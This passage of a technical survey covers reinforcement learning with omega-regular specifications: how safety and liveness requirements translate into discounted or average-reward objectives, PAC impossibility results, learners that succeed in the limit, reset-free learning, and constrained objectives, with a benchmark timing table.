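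If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the slow route only 0.09, so the agent takes the wrong one. Raising the discount factor above about 0.99989 corrects the choice, but with a rarer exit from the waiting area, the agent would choose wrongly at that factor too.

Cleverer rewards don't help:

1. The same rewards must also work when the direct route always succeeds and the waiting area has no exit. The direct route must then earn strictly more, by some margin.
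2. Add an exit that is so rare that it hardly ever opens during the steps with any appreciable discounted weight. The value of the slow route changes by much less than the margin.
3. Lower the success probability of the direct route slightly below 1. Its value also changes by much less than the margin.
4. The discounted objective still favours the direct route, but only the slow route now reaches the target with certainty.

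The proof never uses the fact that the reward machine is finite, so unlimited memory would not rescue the translation.

Average reward has no such difficulty. A reward machine with two states gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent reaches the target and 1 per step from then on. The reward rates are 0.9 for the direct route and 1 for the slow one, no matter how rare the exit is. Swapping the two rewards produces a reward machine for "always avoid", which gives 1 per step until the first failure and 0 afterwards. Because the reward machine's state records the failure, the unsafe states don't have to be absorbing.

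A requirement that something happen infinitely often is harder to translate. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 on each step that a device works. One option has a 0.9 probability of working on every step and a 0.1 probability of never working, while another is certain to work on every tenth step. Maximizing expected average reward selects the first option, since its rate is 0.9 rather than 0.1, even though it has only a 0.9 probability of working infinitely often and the second is certain to. Alur and colleagues showed that every reward machine that reads only the labels, and is the same for all processes, has this problem. They left open whether a reward machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

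### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

Le and colleagues showed that a logical specification can be translated into average reward, but that the translation requires memory. In their example, a car can stay on the road, or drive to the station and return on the next step. Without memory, each kind of step has a fixed reward, whatever happened earlier.

A car that satisfies the requirement visits the station once and then stays on the road forever. The visit takes two steps, which don't affect the long-run average, so the car's reward rate is the reward for staying on the road. A car that never visits the station has the same reward rate. If the first policy is optimal, so is the second, although it violates the requirement with certainty. This failure occurs even though every transition is known and deterministic.

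A reward machine that counts visits solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise. The car must then visit exactly once to achieve a reward rate of 1. It may still wait a million steps before going, because the requirement has no deadline and the delay does not affect the long-run average.

### The general construction

The general translation uses *end components*. An end component is a set of states, with a set of allowed actions in each, in which the agent can stay forever and reach every state from every other. Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component of the product is *accepting* if a run that keeps visiting all of its states satisfies the specification.

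Giving the agent a reward of 1 on every step it spends in an accepting end component does not guarantee that it meets the specification, because such a component may contain a smaller one that isn't accepting. Suppose a robot must visit its charger infinitely often. From its workshop, it can either stay there or go to the charger and return on the next step. The two rooms together form an accepting end component, so a robot that never left the workshop would earn 1 per step and violate the requirement.

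Le and colleagues therefore use only accepting end components with a single allowed action in each state. In this example, the robot must keep going to the charger and back. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 on each step while the agent follows the prescribed actions, and 0 forever once the agent deviates. A run's average reward is 1 if it eventually follows the prescribed actions forever, and 0 otherwise.

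Under this scheme, a policy's reward rate never exceeds its probability of satisfying the specification, and the best reward rate equals the best probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best rate is therefore within 0.01 of the best probability. However, a policy's rate can be far below its probability of satisfying the specification. A robot that visits the charger on every hundredth step satisfies the requirement with certainty, but its reward rate is 0 because it doesn't follow the prescribed actions.

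Computing the end components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the possible transitions aren't known in advance, the reward machine records every transition seen so far and computes the end components from that record. A new transition can change the end components, so it also cancels the penalty for an earlier deviation. Mistakes about the end components don't last, because an agent that follows a loop forever will, with probability 1, eventually take any unseen exit from that loop.

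The record makes the reward machine enormous, because a product with 40 possible transitions has about a trillion possible records. When the possible transitions are known, the reward machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

To learn with a reward machine, an agent treats the pair of process state and reward-machine state as a single state. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) confirms that any policy has the same expected average reward in this combined process as in the original one. But the combined process is usually multichain. For example, the car can drive back to the same place on the road, but it can't undo its second visit to the petrol station. Most convergence proofs for average-reward learning therefore don't apply.

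### The same sensitivity makes safety hard to learn

Average reward can express the requirement "never fail" because an event can affect it no matter how rare or distant that event is. For the same reason, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of policies.

Alur and colleagues give an example based on earlier work. An agent can hold its position forever, which keeps it safe with probability 1, or make a move that always leads to a failure. Suppose the probabilities change by one in a million, so that holding fails with that probability on each step and moving leads to permanent safety with that probability. Holding forever now has probability 0 of staying safe, because a failure eventually happens, while moving at once has a probability of one in a million and is the optimal choice. An agent that planned with these slightly wrong probabilities would choose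 the worst policy in the original process.

Discounted objectives are *robust*, meaning that a small enough error in the probabilities causes only a small loss, but safety and average-reward objectives are not. Alur and colleagues proved that no reduction from safety to discounted reward guarantees that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal, even if the reduction can change the process. The result applies to reductions that use at most a fixed number of original steps for each new one.

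This sensitivity also rules out the usual finite-sample guarantees. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learner finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of mistakes it may make before then depends only on the size of the problem, the permitted error and the required confidence. Alur and colleagues proved that no such learner exists for safety specifications.

The proof compares two processes that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose a system has two operating modes. In one process, mode A never fails and mode B fails once in a billion steps on average. In the other process, the roles are reversed. In either process, a learner that observes a million steps has at least a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. If it sees none, its data are the same for both processes, so it treats them the same way. But in each process, the mode that can fail will eventually do so with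 probability 1 if the system keeps using it. More data wouldn't help in general, because the failure could always be rarer.

Safety specifications have no PAC learner in general, and average reward can express them, so there is no general PAC learner for average reward either. This is consistent with the sample bounds for communicating and weakly communicating processes, which depend on additional quantities such as the diameter or the span. In the two-mode example, the process cannot recover from a failure, so its diameter is infinite.

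A fixed horizon avoids the problem. Over 1,000 steps, the two modes' chances of a failure differ by only about one in a million, so a learner can ignore the difference. Alur and colleagues cite a theorem by Yang, Littman and Carbin that a PAC learner exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. This condition holds for "no failure in the first 1,000 steps" but not for "no failure ever".

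Knowing a minimum probability for every possible transition also helps. If that minimum is 0.01 and about 460 trials of an action cause no failure, the learner can be 99% confident that the action can't cause one directly. Without a known minimum, no number of trials would justify that confidence.

### Learning in the limit

A weaker guarantee is still possible, in which the learner's policies eventually become optimal but we can't say when. Le and colleagues obtained it by solving a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, the learner uses discount factor $1-1/k$ and looks for a policy whose discounted value is within $1/k$ of the best, with failure probability at most $1/k^2$.

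The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. If a deterministic stationary policy has a lower reward rate than the best one, its shortfall in discounted reward grows in proportion to $k$, while the permitted error shrinks. After some round, every successful search therefore returns a policy with the best reward rate. For the original repairable machine, starting in working order, this happens from round 22, when the discount factor passes the critical value of 20/21, but the learner has no way to identify that round as the threshold.

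Le and colleagues say that this was the first convergence proof for average-reward learning without assumptions about the Markov chains. Combined with their translation, the proof shows that an agent can learn any omega-regular specification in the limit. Yu and Heidt have since given algorithms that handle multichain processes without reducing them to discounted problems, but the algorithms work only when the possible transitions are known.

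Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that the discount factors are unrelated to the structure of the process and that Le and colleagues did not implement their method. Palasamudram and colleagues work directly on "eventually reach", which is enough for all omega-regular specifications. A graph calculation finds the product states from which the agent can satisfy the specification with certainty, and the remaining problem is to maximize the probability of reaching one of them.

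In stage $k$, their learner guesses that every possible transition has a probability of at least $1/2^k$. It then simulates the process often enough for a PAC guarantee: if the guess is correct, the returned policy is within $1/2^k$ of optimal with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$. If the smallest true probability is 0.01, the guess is correct from stage 7 onward. Once the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, a successful stage must return an exactly optimal policy. With probability 1, all policies after some finite stage are therefore optimal. In tests on standard benchmarks, the learner found optimal policies quickly.

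Their learner stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) needs only one value per state and action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, this cuts the table from up to 10 million entries to 10,000. Its algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount factor. Quasar fixes the value of the target at 1 and of every other terminal state at 0, and moves each remaining estimate towards the best value in the next state.

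The convergence proof assumes that no policy can avoid the terminal states forever. The expected time to termination then makes the value update a contraction under a suitable measure of error, as a discount factor otherwise would. A version of Quasar that works backwards through each episode when updating values found the optimal value on every benchmark, using orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

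The assumption excludes the case that matters most for safety, where the agent can keep a system running safely forever. "Always careful" is an example, since a working machine never leaves its state. Quasar can handle any process once each region where the agent can stay forever is merged into a single state, but finding these regions requires knowing which transitions are possible.

### Learning without resets

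All these learners can restart the process from its initial state. A system that learns during a single unbroken run can't, and the automaton adds another obstacle. Suppose the specification is that a light eventually stays on forever or eventually stays off forever. An automaton may have to commit irreversibly to "on" or "off". If it commits to the wrong one, the agent learns little from the rest of the run, even if the agent can still reach every state of the process.

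In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues solve this problem for *absolute liveness* specifications. If a run satisfies such a specification, it still does so with any finite sequence of steps added to the start. "Eventually reach", "infinitely often" and "from some point on, never fail" all have this property.

No finite stretch of behaviour can violate an absolute liveness specification. "Never enter this state" is therefore not an absolute liveness specification, because entering the state once violates it permanently. The closest one is "from some point on, never enter this state", which permits any finite number of failures first. This suits an agent that has to learn from its mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a failure that can't be undone.

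The method gives the agent an extra action that resets the automaton to its initial state without changing the state of the process. If the process is communicating, its product with the automaton is then communicating too. A finite number of resets is harmless, because only a finite prefix of the run comes before the last one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton and a penalty for each reset.

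The penalty must be large enough to outweigh any reward gained by returning the automaton forever. If every stationary policy that keeps returning the automaton does so on at least 1% of steps, any penalty above 100 is enough. This percentage depends on the unknown process, so the user has to choose the penalty by trial and error.

Rewarding each accepting transition avoids the conflict that made a similar scheme fail for "infinitely often", where frequent successes outweighed certain ones. In a communicating process, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can satisfy it at all can always reach a place where it does. The method therefore doesn't need to compare degrees of risk.

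Kazemi and colleagues compared Differential Q-learning, using these rewards, with two discounted methods on ten tasks. One discounted method was by Hahn and colleagues and the other by Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first comparison, none of the methods could restart the process. Kazemi and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method and task, training for 10 million steps with each combination. On many tasks, no combination worked for the discounted methods. On every task, the average-reward method satisfied the specification with probability 1 under at least one combination.

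They then tuned all the methods by hand and let only the discounted ones restart. The table shows the training times for five of the ten tasks:

| Task | States in the product | Average reward, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues, with restarts | Bozkurt and colleagues, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 s | 1.12 s | 1.02 s |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
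| adverse | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The average-reward method was fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied on one. It was slower on the two largest, but it had to recover from its own mistakes while the other methods could start again.

The paper also covers maximizing average reward among the policies that satisfy the specification. Suppose the two-room robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in the workshop and must visit the charger infinitely often. If it works for $k$ steps between visits and each visit takes two steps, its average reward is $k/(k+2)$. A large enough fixed $k$ brings this as close to 1 as desired. To reach exactly 1, the robot has to keep increasing $k$ over time, so that the share of time spent charging goes to 0.

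"Infinitely often" is a weak requirement for maintenance or inspection. An operator who inspects a plant after 1 year, then after 2 more, then after 4 more, doubling the gap each time, satisfies it. A minimum long-run rate of inspections would rule out this schedule, and a maximum gap between inspections would be stricter.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

Combining safety and success in a single formula can hide the trade-off between them. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, describe an agent with two actions. The cautious action is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The risky action enters an unsafe state 40% of the time but reaches the target safely slightly more than half the time. An agent that maximises the probability of "reach the target and never be unsafe" chooses the risky action.

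Wagner and colleagues instead treat safety as a constraint. The agent maximises its chance of reaching the target while avoiding unsafe states with probability at least 0.9. The best policy takes the risky action with probability 1/4, which gives a $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ chance of an unsafe state, the most the constraint allows.

The best policy may also need to make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Suppose that on each step a plant can either run an experiment or shut down permanently. The objective is to run the experiment infinitely often, and the constraint is that the experiments must eventually stop with probability at least 0.9. A stationary policy with any positive chance of shutting down on each step will eventually shut down and so never achieve the objective, while one with no such chance never meets the constraint. The best policy chooses randomly once at the start,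 shutting down with probability 0.9 and running forever with probability 0.1.

Wagner and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal policy that chooses randomly at the start between two stationary policies on the product. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, a single stationary policy is enough. The difference matters for safety because a system can meet a 90% constraint by behaving safely in nine runs out of ten and deliberately violating the requirement in the tenth. A designer who wouldn't accept this has to demand probability 1 or limit the risk within each run.

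Translating the objective and the constraint into rewards separately can make them conflict even when a single policy satisfies both. Suppose a robot can stay in its workshop, stay at a charger in the next room, or cross from either room to the other. With probability 1, it must visit the workshop infinitely often (its objective) and the charger infinitely often (its constraint). Moving back and forth satisfies both. But Le and colleagues' construction may prescribe "stay in the workshop" for the objective and "stay at the charger" for the constraint, since each is the simplest way to satisfy its own formula. The robot must then settle at the charger to meet the translated constraint, which violates the objective. This happens because the construction penalizes deviating from the prescribed behavior, so some runs that satisfy the original formula get a reward rate of 0.

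Wagner and colleagues correct this by giving the agent extra actions that announce which end component it intends to stay in. Both reward machines receive this announcement. If the announced component satisfies both formulas, both machines give a reward of 1 per step, so the robot can announce the loop between the rooms to receive both rewards. This produces an average-reward problem with a limit on a second average, and its optimal policies are also optimal for the original problem.

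They also give a learner that works without this translation. It estimates the transition probabilities from data and solves a linear program for the best policy under those estimates. Both the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint go to 0 as the amount of data grows. As in the unconstrained case, no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee that the current policy is close to meeting a 90% safety limit. An operator who needs that guarantee must either know more about the process, such as a lower bound on its transition probabilities, or require safety only up to a deadline.
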